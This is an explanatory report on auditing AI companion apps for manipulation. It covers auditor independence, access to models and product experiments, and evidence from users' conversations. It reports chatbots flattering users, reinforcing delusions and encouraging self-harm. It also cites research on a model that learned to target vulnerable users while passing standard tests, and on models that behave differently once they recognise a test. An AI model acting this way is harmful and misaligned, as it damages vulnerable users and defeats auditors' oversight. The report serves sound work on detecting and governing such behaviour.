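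Back-checks suit the measurement of propensity well because a second team can repeat it, just as it can put the same instrument in the same chimney. For the companion app, the team could send the same thousand goodbyes to the same version of the character and compare the number of clinging replies. Repeating an efficacy experiment with 2,180 people would cost about as much as the original. Severity has no true reading to compare with, so an auditor who earned a bonus for agreeing with the back-checker would learn to guess the back-checker's opinion.

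Back-checks also deter less in a small field. If each report has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies 15 of them will escape detection only 3.5% of the time (0.8¹⁵). An auditor who does four manipulation audits a year and falsifies all of them will escape 41% of the time. The regulator would have to check about 57% of audits to bring that down to 3.5%. Re-examining one in ten would be a start, but too little to deter dishonest auditors.

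Gujarat kept much of the new arrangement. In January 2015, the regulator began assigning auditors at random, setting their fee in advance and having academic experts recheck their work, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study. India's national rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random and bar those with earlier consultancy or financial ties to the project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But the rules leave payment to later government guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). If the fee is too low to cover the measurements, random assignment may achieve little.

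### Shopping for a rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency would go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, and many top-rated securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

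Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of conflicts of interest at credit rating agencies. In the first, the staff who monitored one agency's existing ratings judged risk more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap predicted later downgrades. The second compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, these studies found only correlations, but they examined large firms with reputations to protect.

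A company can shop around for a misleading clean report even when every auditor is honest. Suppose the companion app does manipulate its users, and a competent auditor has a 30% chance of missing it. If the company commissions five audits and publishes only the most flattering, it has an 83% chance of getting at least one clean report (1 − 0.7⁵), assuming the auditors' misses are independent. A buyer should ask how many audits the company has started and how many it has published. A public register that lists each audit before testing begins would let anyone check how many were started.

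### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest remedy is to put minimum conditions in the auditor's contract. Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote one set, AEF-1, for the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), AEF-1 requires enough access, computing power and time for a thorough assessment, and gives the evaluator control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. It also rules out payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. People who own shares in the company, or whose close relatives do, cannot take part in the evaluation. These conditions cost the company little more than the price of a longer audit, but they still allow it to choose the auditor and to switch to another the following year.

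In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a public register of auditors' ties to companies, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and companies in either direction, and strict separation between auditing and consulting. Lead auditors couldn't own shares in the company being audited, and anyone else on the audit who did would have to disclose it. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for lenient auditors. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they are proposing rules for their own field.

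These rules reduce the choice of auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist organisations that assess the safety of frontier AI employ only a few hundred people full-time. Their proposal would let a recent company employee do a narrow task as a subcontractor, if the audit justified and disclosed it. It also asks auditors to avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of yearly fees. With clients of equal size, an auditor needs at least seven to stay under 15% and eleven to stay under 10%. A small firm that does four manipulation audits a year would exceed both limits, because each audit provides a quarter of its income. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI auditing may need a higher limit.

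Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice of auditor away from the company. The law would require AI companies to pay sliding-scale fees into a common fund. Neither companies nor auditors would have a role in governing the fund's administrator, which would assign an approved auditor to each audit and pay for the work in stages. Auditors would bid by submitting a plan, and a committee would compare prices only among technically adequate bids. The company could object to an auditor over a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but couldn't name a replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the company nor the first auditor could veto.

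This resembles the Gujarat arrangement, but there the researchers assigned auditors at random. Here the committee would choose among bids, so companies could lobby it. Auditors would also get no bonus for accuracy, although poor reviews of their work would count against them in later bids. The Gujarat results therefore support the general idea more strongly than they support this version.

A pooled fund needs legislation and institutions that don't exist yet. Honest audits also cost more. In Gujarat, the fixed fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but nobody has made a similar estimate for manipulation audits. The funding has a precedent in the fees American drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the government's review of their products. An earlier proposal,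 Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, relied on frontier AI companies to pool the money voluntarily, with their own industry body starting the fund. That would be quicker to set up, but the companies could stop paying.

Whoever commissions an audit of the companion app this year can get part of the benefit by contract.

| Decision | Term to ask for | Main cost |
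|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The regulator or customer chooses, and the company may object only to a documented conflict or lack of qualifications | The auditor may start out knowing little about the app |
| Who pays | The company pays a fixed fee to a third party, which releases it in stages | The fee must cover the full work, including experiments |
| Who sets the scope | The auditor writes the plan before testing and records any later changes | The company can't keep the audit small and cheap |
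| Who approves staff | The company may ask for security checks but can't reject critics | Disputes can delay the start |
| Who can edit or delay the report | The company gets a few weeks to correct facts and mark confidential details | Bad news may come out before the app is fixed |
| What else the auditor sells | No other work for the company for a set period before and after | Fewer firms will bid |

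### Control of the report

A company has good reasons to see a draft of the audit report, since the auditor may have misunderstood a feature, quoted a real user's conversation or revealed a security flaw. Kalkar and colleagues would let the company dispute findings, giving its reasons, and correct the problems it accepts. An independent panel would review technical disputes, and anything still unresolved would stay on the record. The company and the body that approves auditors would receive the full report, while the public would get a short statement of the scope, the result and its limits.

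They would also let an auditor conclude that there was too little evidence to judge. Without that option, the company could get a clean report by withholding its records. The public statement would have to list the questions the auditor couldn't answer, or customers might read "no conclusion" as a pass.

Redactions are harder to check because outsiders can't see what was removed. The auditor can help by stating publicly whether the redactions were reasonable, as the evaluation organisation METR did after reading the unredacted version of one company's safety document. But an auditor who hopes to test the company's next model may hesitate to criticise the redactions. Brundage and colleagues warn that depending on future access can lead evaluators to soften their conclusions, even if nobody asks them to.

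### Public bodies or private auditors

A government auditor doesn't depend on the company it audits for future contracts. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, most of them American, to see when governments do the work themselves. Public bodies were more involved when the information was sensitive, the checks were expensive, the risks were uncertain and the potential harm to outsiders was large. In aviation, public bodies take part in writing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. The study doesn't measure which arrangement works best.

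By those criteria, the case for using public auditors to test for manipulation is mixed. Uncertain risks, expensive experiments and private conversations all favour a public auditor. But companion apps are numerous and change often, which favours private auditors because a public body can't expand quickly. A sensible split would be for the regulator to write the codebook and judge the evidence, while private teams run the tests.

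Stein and colleagues estimated that public bodies in the EU or the US might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year by early 2026, while its American counterpart had far less. Governments have since put more effort into supervising outside evaluators. AISI (2026) reports that an international network of public institutes has completed its first best-practice guidance for these evaluators. The American state laws described earlier rely mainly on private auditors, and the EU's AI Office is buying its manipulation tests from contractors.

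Public auditors depend on politicians for their budgets. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body approving auditors may need protection from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. The American audit inspector was nearly abolished in 2025, which suggests that this concern is justified.

### Shared outlook and borrowed computers

Some dependencies don't appear in any contract. Evaluators and AI company staff often know one another, move in the same professional circles and share a view of which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues cite Miranda Bogen and colleagues at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups. An auditor from these circles might think of AI risk mainly as bioweapons and cyberattacks, and write severity rules that give little weight to harms such as a year of lost sleep. A register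 of financial ties wouldn't reveal this problem, because no money would have changed hands.

Adding a sleep clinician and a few former users of companion apps to the team would help, as would asking someone outside the field to criticise the codebook before testing. The opposite bias is also possible, since a psychologist who has campaigned for a ban on companion apps has something to lose if the audit finds no manipulation, and should disclose that. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators will have opinions, but expect them to keep those opinions from deciding the findings.

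Auditors can also depend on others for computing power. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African projects that evaluated AI, and asked who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and access to models. Projects whose African teams controlled only the design achieved partial independence at most, while the two whose teams also controlled their resources achieved a high degree of independence. This result follows partly from the definitions, because the researchers count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, but treat free computing credits from an AI provider as only partly the evaluator's own.

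Adan and colleagues found a similar division of work among governments. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no published record of it running any models. The institutes that led the exercise ran the models and built the scoring tools. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The records can't establish that the division of work caused those errors, but the people best placed to notice them had little control over the tools.

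An auditor of the companion app could be in a similar position. If the auditor's simulated users and automated judge run on free credits from the developer that supplies the app's model, the developer can withdraw the credits or change the judge during the audit. The auditor should pay for its own computing and keep a fixed copy of an openly available model as a second judge. This needn't be expensive. One of the two highly independent African projects used university hardware and some rented cloud computing, with no outside funding.

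### The case for insiders

Strict independence can exclude useful expertise, because the people closest to a product often understand it best. In Stein and colleagues' comparison, a company's internal auditors score poorly on independence but know the product and have access to records in ways that outsiders don't. An engineer who spent a year choosing between versions of the companion app may remember the test in which a clinging goodbye outperformed a plain one, while an outside auditor could take weeks to learn that the test existed. Excluding everyone with past ties to AI companies would also remove many of the people who know how these models learn.

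Insiders' knowledge is a good reason to question them at length but a weak reason to let them decide the audit's findings. A contract can require the company's engineers to answer the auditor's questions and hand over their old test results. In Gujarat, pollution auditors assigned to plants at random reported more truthfully than those the plants had chosen. Their task was simpler than auditing an AI system for manipulation, since they measured standard pollutants and spent about a day at a plant on each visit.

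The companion app takes longer to understand. For complex work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year, so that the effort of learning the client's books isn't wasted. The regulator could appoint the app's auditor for a single term of three years with no renewal. The auditor would have time to learn how the app works and wouldn't be trying to win another contract. But a poor auditor could also stay for three years, so the regulator, but not the company, should be able to dismiss an auditor whose work fails a back-check.

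## Access to the model and the product

A competent, independent auditor can still miss manipulation if the company shows them too little. For the companion app, two companies control access. The app's own company holds the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), the character's memory of past chats and the results of experiments on users. The developer that rents out the model holds its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its replies) and most of the training data. An auditor with permission from only one of them will lack some of this evidence.

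### What an auditor might be given

The table starts with what anyone can use and ends with what only insiders normally see.

| Access | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public app | Does the character pressure the auditor's own test accounts? | How often does this happen to other users, and why? |
| The API | How does the model respond to thousands of repeated messages? | Does the app respond in the same way? |
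| Versions without safeguards | What would the character say if its filters failed? | How often do the filters fail? |
| Raw reasoning text | Does the model write about keeping the user before it pleads with her? | Did that reasoning actually produce the reply? |
| Model internals | Does the model register that a user is lonely, and does this change its replies? | Do the replies affect anyone? |
| Training objectives and reward data | What kinds of reply did training reward? | Which habits did the model learn from them? |
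| System prompts | Did anyone tell the character to prolong chats? | Does it do so without being told? |
| Memory and personalisation settings | Does it treat a user of six months differently from a new one? | Is the long-term user worse off? |
| Results of product experiments | Which versions kept real users longer, and by how much? | Were those users glad they stayed? |

The access in later rows isn't always harder to provide. A company can email its system prompt, but giving an outsider access to a model's internals takes weeks of preparation.

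### The app and the API

Most researchers test models through the API because a program can send thousands of messages overnight. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a Princeton-led audit by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues published in April 2026, checked whether API results also hold for the product people use. The team took OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 and tested each model both through the API and on the ChatGPT website. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API versions were the ones used in ChatGPT, so the results should have been close.

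The team took 14 opening messages from an existing benchmark: five from people with signs of mania or psychosis, five about conspiracies, and four on looser subjects such as AI consciousness. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting, curious user for 20 exchanges. The team ran each opening once on each model by each route, for a total of 56 conversations. For the website conversations, research assistants copied the messages across by hand.

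Two assistants graded every reply for four bad behaviours (sycophancy, escalating the drama, reinforcing a delusion and giving harmful advice) and four good ones (pushing back, calming things down, steering to safer subjects and suggesting outside help). They scored each instance from 1 to 3 for strength, and one reply could contain several.

| Average score per reply | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
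|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bad behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All good behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o scored about 70% higher for bad behaviour through the API than on the website, and its score for suggesting outside help was about one-fortieth as high. GPT-5 scored slightly better through the API, but with 14 conversations in each group, that difference could be chance. An auditor who used only the API would also have overestimated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, because bad behaviour fell by 85% through the API and by 69% on the website.

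The length of the test also mattered. GPT-4o at first reinforced delusions and escalated more through the API than through the product, but the results were similar by about the fifteenth exchange.

The API model also changed while keeping the same name. In mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's launch, a test with the same 14 openings had found roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By early October the ratio had reversed. An automated judge graded both rounds, but human graders' scores for October showed only about 2.6 times as much good behaviour as bad, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

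The study is small, and the graders often disagreed. Their scores correlated at 0.41 overall and only 0.21 for sycophancy, though the main results held whichever grader the team used. Kirgis and colleagues also used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which keep no memory, so they couldn't test their suspicion that memory makes chatbots more likely to reinforce delusions.

Later studies found similar gaps between the API and the chat product in newer models. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, ran nine benchmarks on seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On a test of sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better through the API than in the chat product. GPT-4o had looked worse through the API than in the product, so an auditor can't correct for the gap by adding a fixed margin. The team tried giving the API approximate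 copies of five systems' product prompts, but the average gap shrank only from 6.5 points to 6.4.

How often answers invite the user to continue the conversation can differ between the product and the API, which bears directly on the companion app. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, asked 50 health questions three times each through ChatGPT and through the API. With GPT-5.3, 98% of the answers in ChatGPT included such an invitation, compared with 71% through the API. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 67% in ChatGPT and 99% through the API.

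An auditor who has only API access can report on the model but not on the app, and should state this in the report's title. It is better to run most of the tests through the API and repeat a few hundred in the app. If the results disagree, the app's results should count, because the app is what users get. Wang and colleagues have released a tool that automates such tests, though a product's terms of service may forbid using it without permission.

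### Looking inside the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send messages and read replies (black-box access). With white-box access, an auditor can examine a model's weights and internal activity, as well as retrain it. With "outside-the-box" access, they can also see documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

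Casper and colleagues object to black-box tests mainly because nobody can try every possible message, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. Such tests also don't show what each part of a system contributes. If the companion app replies politely to a goodbye, an outsider can't tell whether the model wrote a polite reply or a filter blocked a plea to stay. A company that knows the test messages could also correct the replies to those messages without changing the underlying behavior.

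Sycophancy illustrates what access to a model's internals could add to an audit. Suppose an auditor worries that a model will flatter conservatives and liberals differently. Black-box tests can support the claim that it won't only with examples in which it didn't. Showing that the model's internal activity contains no information about the user's politics would be stronger evidence that it can't tailor its flattery to them.

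This approach would help less with the companion app. A good companion has to recognize that a user is grieving to respond kindly, so the auditor would almost certainly find grief represented in the model. It would be harder to determine whether the model uses that representation to keep her talking. Even so, the auditing game described earlier supports Casper and colleagues' general point, since only the teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective.

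*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, partly because its results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. The Princeton results show that this guarantee holds only if the auditor tests the deployed product. The two papers are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary without being enough.

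### Targets and experiments

Auditors can often learn how a plea affects real users from the company's own experiments, but not from the model's weights. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to some users at random and compares them with users who keep the old one. An auditor needs the same design to measure efficacy, and the company's tests usually include far more users than an auditor could afford to recruit.

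*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving an engaging chatbot while it was in public use, describes an A/B test for every model update. The tests ran for a week and judged success mainly by how many people used the chatbot and how much they used it. A week is too short to reveal lasting harm, and longer use is not harmful in itself.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why an auditor should still ask for the results of such tests. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the standard test results generally looked good and that users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. Within days, OpenAI began withdrawing the update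 because the model was flattering users and validating their doubts and anger.

Four employees said that users in an A/B test of a ChatGPT update were more likely to return daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the updated version too eager to keep conversations going. An auditor who saw only the standard tests would probably have passed the update, but the A/B results and the testers' objections together would have shown that people were returning more often to a chatbot that staff thought was flattering them. The model's weights would not have revealed either fact.

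People also return to useful products, as OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out. To separate the two explanations, the auditor has to read and compare conversations from both arms of the test. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued more than twice as long after a chatbot expressed romantic interest. This is only a correlation, but a company that chooses versions by chat length could end up selecting for such messages.

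The auditor should ask for the results of rejected versions too. If the companion app's company once tried a plain goodbye and dropped it because sessions got shorter, the record would show that the clinging version prolongs sessions and that the company knew it. The company's targets are also worth requesting. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo stating a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. An auditor can use a target like that to decide which product changes to examine first, though it isn't evidence of manipulation.

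Reward data can help auditors find victims of manipulation whom ordinary tests miss. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A random sample of 300 users would include about six whom the model would encourage.

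The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The reasoning the researchers had them write out was full of justifications for whatever training had rewarded, so an auditor shouldn't treat such text as a reliable account of why a model acted as it did. The researchers invented the vulnerable users and made them fairly easy to recognise, but the finding still gives an auditor good reason to ask whose ratings trained the companion app's character.

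### Assurance levels

The more an auditor has seen, the stronger the conclusion they can defend. Brundage and colleagues turn this into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), designed for frontier AI companies. The sample conclusions in the table apply that scale to the companion app.

| Level | Typical access | Duration and estimated cost | Conclusion it might support | What it could miss |
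|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions, reasoning text, filters that can be switched off, some internal documents | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | "In three weeks of tests, we found no sign that this version pressures users to stay" | Differences between documents and practice, and any concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of training logs and data, decision records, staff interviews | Months, $1 million or more | "We repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules" | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and long-running concealment |
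| AAL-3, high | All models and training data, with power to examine any decision | Several years, several million dollars a year | "We monitored every release this year and found none that pressured users to stay" | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Continuous, several million dollars a year | "The finding holds even if the company tried to deceive us" | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

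Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and even the lowest would be expensive for the developer of a small companion app.

The scale covers addiction to AI among other risks, but the typical access it lists for each level doesn't mention product experiments, which are some of the most useful evidence for a manipulation audit. An auditor with the app's A/B results but no access to the weights could say more about the app's effect on users than one with only the weights. Whoever commissions the audit should therefore ask for these results at every level. Writing that request into AEF-1's access terms would make them easier to enforce.

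### Models that recognise a test

A test may overstate or understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises that it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), an inquiry into a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that models might misbehave more often if they think their surroundings are simulated, and less often if they realise their conduct is being tested. In the inquiry's simulated tests, most of the models questioned whether the internet services they reached were real in more than half of their runs.

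Those were tests of hacking, but the companion app's model could also pick up signs that it is being tested. A user who mentions a dead husband, says she sleeps badly and types "goodnight" within four exchanges looks rather like a test case, so the character might let her go politely.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between how often a model mentions being tested unprompted and how well it can tell tests from real use when asked. An auditor should measure both, because a model that never mentions a test may still be able to recognise one. With the reasoning text, the auditor can also compare the conversations where the model suspected a test with the rest. If the character pleads in 5% of the suspected tests and 30% of the other conversations, the overall rate probably understates what users experience.

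More realistic tests help prevent a model from identifying them as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured in three ways how often GPT-5.2 identified conversations as tests. In simulations of ordinary use, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, and much closer to them than the rates in conventional tests of conduct. GPT-5.2 also identified some real conversations as tests, partly because people try out chatbots for fun. A realistic test of the companion app would include typing errors, uneventful evening chats and weeks of history before the user says goodbye.

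### Products that change after the audit

When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic April update, it first changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem before the older model was back in place. The companion app's company could make its character more sycophantic just as quickly, the day after an auditor leaves. It might also think the change too minor to announce. OpenAI admits that it didn't proactively announce the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

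Brundage and colleagues want each finding to be recorded with the model version, safety settings and route of access it depends on, and to expire when any of these changes materially. Things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, need a thorough review perhaps once a year. A new model or a serious incident should prompt its own review, and software can monitor everyday behaviour continuously. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be before an auditor has to start again.

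For the companion app, the auditor could send 1,000 goodbye messages to the live product every week. If about 37% of replies are manipulative, that sample is enough to estimate the rate to within three percentage points. At the usual 5% significance level, two or three of the year's 52 checks would raise a false alarm, so the auditor should repeat a surprising result before accusing anyone. The contract should also require the company to tell the auditor about any change to the model, system prompt, memory or the metric it uses to choose new versions.

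### Why companies limit access

Companies have good reasons to be cautious about giving auditors access. A leaked model could help competitors and criminals, privacy law restricts who may read users' data, and an auditor with several AI clients could carry secrets from one to another. A company may also worry that its A/B test results will be used in a lawsuit.

Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection against leaks. One technical protection is an interface that runs the auditor's analyses on the developer's computers, so the auditor gets the results but can't copy the model. The auditor could first write and debug the analyses on a mock version. Physical protection means the auditor works in a secure room at the company, as international nuclear inspectors work on site. Legal protection includes confidentiality agreements and penalties for leaks, which financial auditors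 already accept. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

Secure hardware could eventually protect both sides by hiding the model from the auditor and the tests from the company. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

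Simpler arrangements would cover most of what matters for the companion app. The company could let the auditor read the system prompt and reward rules on a company laptop, and could report A/B test results as percentage changes, without revealing revenue or user numbers. Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference if the company still refuses and gives no adequate reason. If a company chooses between versions of its app by session length and won't disclose the results, the auditor should at least name the missing records in the public statement and decline to give the app a clean report.

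## Access to users and their conversations

An auditor can read the companion app's system prompt and test its character thousands of times without learning how the app affected its users. Reading users' side of the conversation helps, but most of the scores that Shen and colleagues computed from transcripts had no significant relation to how much people's beliefs shifted. The auditor therefore needs both real conversations and a way to ask about or measure their effects on people. The table compares six ways to get this evidence.

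| Source | What it shows | Whom it misses | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated chat logs | Months of real conversation | People who deleted their chats, feel ashamed or never noticed a problem | Exposing the donor and everyone she wrote about |
| Summaries computed by the company | How often something happens across all users | Anyone whose case the company's software fails to recognise | The company picks flattering definitions |
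| Company logs in a secure room | A random sample, including uneventful chats | People who use temporary chats or delete them | Strangers read confidences that users never agreed to share |
| Surveys and interviews | Why people stayed and how they felt later | People who don't reply, or can't tell that anything influenced them | Leading questions, or distress |
| Complaints and incident reports | Severe harm that nobody thought to test for | Most people with milder harm | Mistaking publicity for frequency |
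| Controlled experiments | Whether the app caused the change | People too young or too ill to take part | Harming the participants |

### Logs that users donate

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a Stanford-led team collected logs from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, one of whom had died by suicide. Some had answered a survey about chatbots that might unintentionally cause harm, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group.

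The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples and wrote 28 codes for things that users and chatbots did, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. A language model then applied the codes to every message.

It labelled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages sycophantic, and found signs of delusion in more than 45% of all messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm 69 times. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. Users wrote about hurting other people 82 times. The chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 33.3%.

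These figures describe people whom the researchers chose because something had gone wrong. They left out logs that showed no delusions, so the 45% doesn't measure how common delusions are among chatbot users. They also had no comparison group. If chatbots flatter contented users just as often, flattery alone doesn't explain the harm. The researchers had no diagnoses or medical records either, so they couldn't tell who had been ill before they started chatting.

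An auditor who invites everyone to donate their logs will still get a skewed sample. Suppose 2% of the companion app's users have come to serious harm. If 25% of those users agree to donate, compared with 5% of other users, harmed users will make up about 9% of the donors. If only 1% of them agree because they are ashamed, they will make up 0.4%. Serious harm would appear more than twenty times as common in the first sample as in the second.

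Donated logs are better for building tests than for estimating rates. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 conversation histories of up to 20 messages each from 18 of the same participants and had newer models write the chatbot's replies. After each reply they went back to the original transcript, so the newer model's reply could not change the user's next message. Another model scored the replies for 16 behaviours.

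GPT-5.4 reinforced delusions in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. That comparison overstates the improvement, because Moore and colleagues had selected passages where the original chatbot behaved badly. When they reran GPT-4o, which had produced most of the originals, on the same histories, the rate was only 50.3%. That figure is therefore the better baseline for an auditor assessing GPT-5.4. They expected a drop because of how they chose the passages, but they suspect that ChatGPT's memory or system prompt, which the test left out, also made the original conversations worse.

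Models also differed widely in how often their replies built a relationship with the user, for example by declaring romantic feelings, which matters for companion apps. The rate ranged from 7.1% for GPT-5.4-mini to 53.4% for a version of Grok 4.20. Longer histories also made some behaviour worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the start of a conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

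Eighteen people is a very small sample, and their contributions ranged from 3 passages to 99. But the main comparisons between models kept their direction when the team left out any one participant. A good result shows only that a model handled these 18 people's troubles better than other models did, and Moore and colleagues warn against calling such a model clinically safe. OpenAI and Google helped fund both studies.

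### The company's own records

A company can count how often something occurs across all its conversations without showing any of them to outsiders. For example, Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were for emotional support, advice or companionship, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The research group Transluce has already worked with anonymised patterns supplied to it.

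Such counts depend on the software that sorts the messages. The Stanford team's software flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers who read them all confirmed only 82. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts. They couldn't read the hundreds of thousands of messages the software hadn't flagged, so nobody knows how many it missed.

The auditor of the companion app could write the definitions, have the company run the software on every conversation, and then check a few hundred flagged and unflagged conversations in a secure room. The auditor would read them on the company's equipment and could take away notes and totals, but no copies. The auditor should also choose the sample, because the company could leave out users who have trouble ending a conversation, such as those who type "goodnight" four times before leaving.

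### Asking users, and waiting for them to complain

Interviews can uncover things that logs don't contain. A user might explain that she now says goodnight to her chatbot character before her husband comes upstairs, because he has started to mind. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, describes a six-month interview study in which people who started using a chatbot for tasks often drifted into intimacy with it. Some became dependent or isolated.

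Survey results depend heavily on the question. According to JCOTS, the UK's AI Security Institute found that about a third of respondents had used chatbots for emotional support in the past year. The institute estimates that 8% of British adults do so weekly. An auditor studying dependence needs the weekly figure, or ideally a nightly one. People also can't report influence they didn't notice, so surveys tend to miss the subtlest manipulation.

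Complaints are a worse measure of frequency. People in De Freitas and colleagues' study who saw the most effective farewell were no more inclined to quit or to warn others. Severe cases do become public through bereaved families, courts and newspapers. According to JCOTS, by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and *The New York Times* had documented more than 50 psychological crises linked to chatbots. An auditor can learn from these cases which harms to look for, but not how many of ChatGPT's users they affect.

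Companies could make reports of harm far more useful by sharing borderline cases too. The Stanford paper *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* recommends that they put anonymised records of harm, and of worrying use that didn't end in harm, in secure repositories for independent researchers and health authorities. JCOTS found that commercial chatbots lack independent incident reporting.

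Only an experiment can show that the app caused a change, and it can also measure effects outside the chat. JCOTS describes an experiment in which researchers assigned about 3,000 people to different chatbots. Those given a sycophantic chatbot later found that dealing with other people took more effort, and they were less satisfied with their social lives.

### Who can demand the data

*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), published by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways researchers can request data from the largest platforms and search engines under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. They can ask a company directly for data that is already public. For any other data, a national regulator must vet them first. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so researchers studying manipulation would nearly always need vetting.

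An auditor who is vetted as a researcher could get much of the data they want. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), vetted researchers can ask for people's engagement histories, the data used to personalise recommendations and the results of A/B tests. A company can't refuse simply because the data are commercially valuable, though it can ask for stricter security.

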